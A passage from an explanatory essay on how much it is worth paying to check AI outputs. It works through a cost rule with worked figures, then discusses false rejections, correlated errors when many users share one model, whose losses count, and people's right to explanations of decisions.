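| Restaurant suggestion | 80% | $20 | $3.60 |
| Routine contract | 98% | $10,000 | $180 |
| Bridge calculation | 99.8% | $1,000,000 | $1,800 |

A second check is worth less than the first. In the $10,000 example, 982 outputs pass the first check and only 2 of them are wrong, so a second check that is just as good and independent of the first is worth about $18 per output.

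The rule assumes that the check never rejects a correct output. If it rejects a share f of them, and each rejection costs F dollars, the limit falls by p × f × F. With f = 0.05 and F = $1,000, the limit falls by $49, from $180 to $131.

The answer also depends on choosing the right p. With the same d and L, a check on the clinic's general-purpose model is worth $540 if p is the model's overall accuracy of 94%, but $4,050 if p is its 55% accuracy on children's doses.

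### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares average losses, so it ignores whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 clinics ask the same question, and each consults a different specialist who has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the specialists' errors are independent, about 20 clinics get a wrong answer. If the clinics all use one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 2% chance that they all get a wrong answer, and otherwise none do. The average is 20 either way, but 1,000 injured patients at once could overwhelm hospitals. But a single check of the shared answer protects every clinic, so together they should be willing to pay up to $180,000 for it.

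Asking a different model for a second opinion may not help much. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 questions and found that, without documents to consult, many models gave dangerous answers to some of the same questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, but shared failures make a second opinion less useful whatever their cause. Giving the clinical models clean evidence greatly reduced the dangerous answers, so finding a good source may be a better use of money than asking another model.

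The rule also leaves open whose losses count. If a wrongly refused loan costs the applicant $10,000 but the bank only $100, the bank will value a check at $1.80 and skip it. Counting everyone's losses corrects the calculation but doesn't settle the question of consent. An investor can choose to gamble on an unchecked output, but the loan applicant never agreed to bear the risk so that the bank could save money on checks.

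Some decisions also require reasons even when giving them prevents no errors. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that fair procedure requires people to be able to explain important decisions. It opposes using AI in ways that leave people only to check its outputs, but allows opaque systems to support high-risk decisions in other ways. For government decisions, Verfassungsblog recommends keeping the standard of explanation that applies to human officials. The agency would then stay fully responsible, and people could question its decisions in ordinary language.

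This duty applies only when someone uses an output to decide how to treat a person, so nobody has a right to an explanation of why 8,051 is composite. Under the cost rule, a phone contract like CK's would rarely justify an expensive check, but she still had a right to an explanation.
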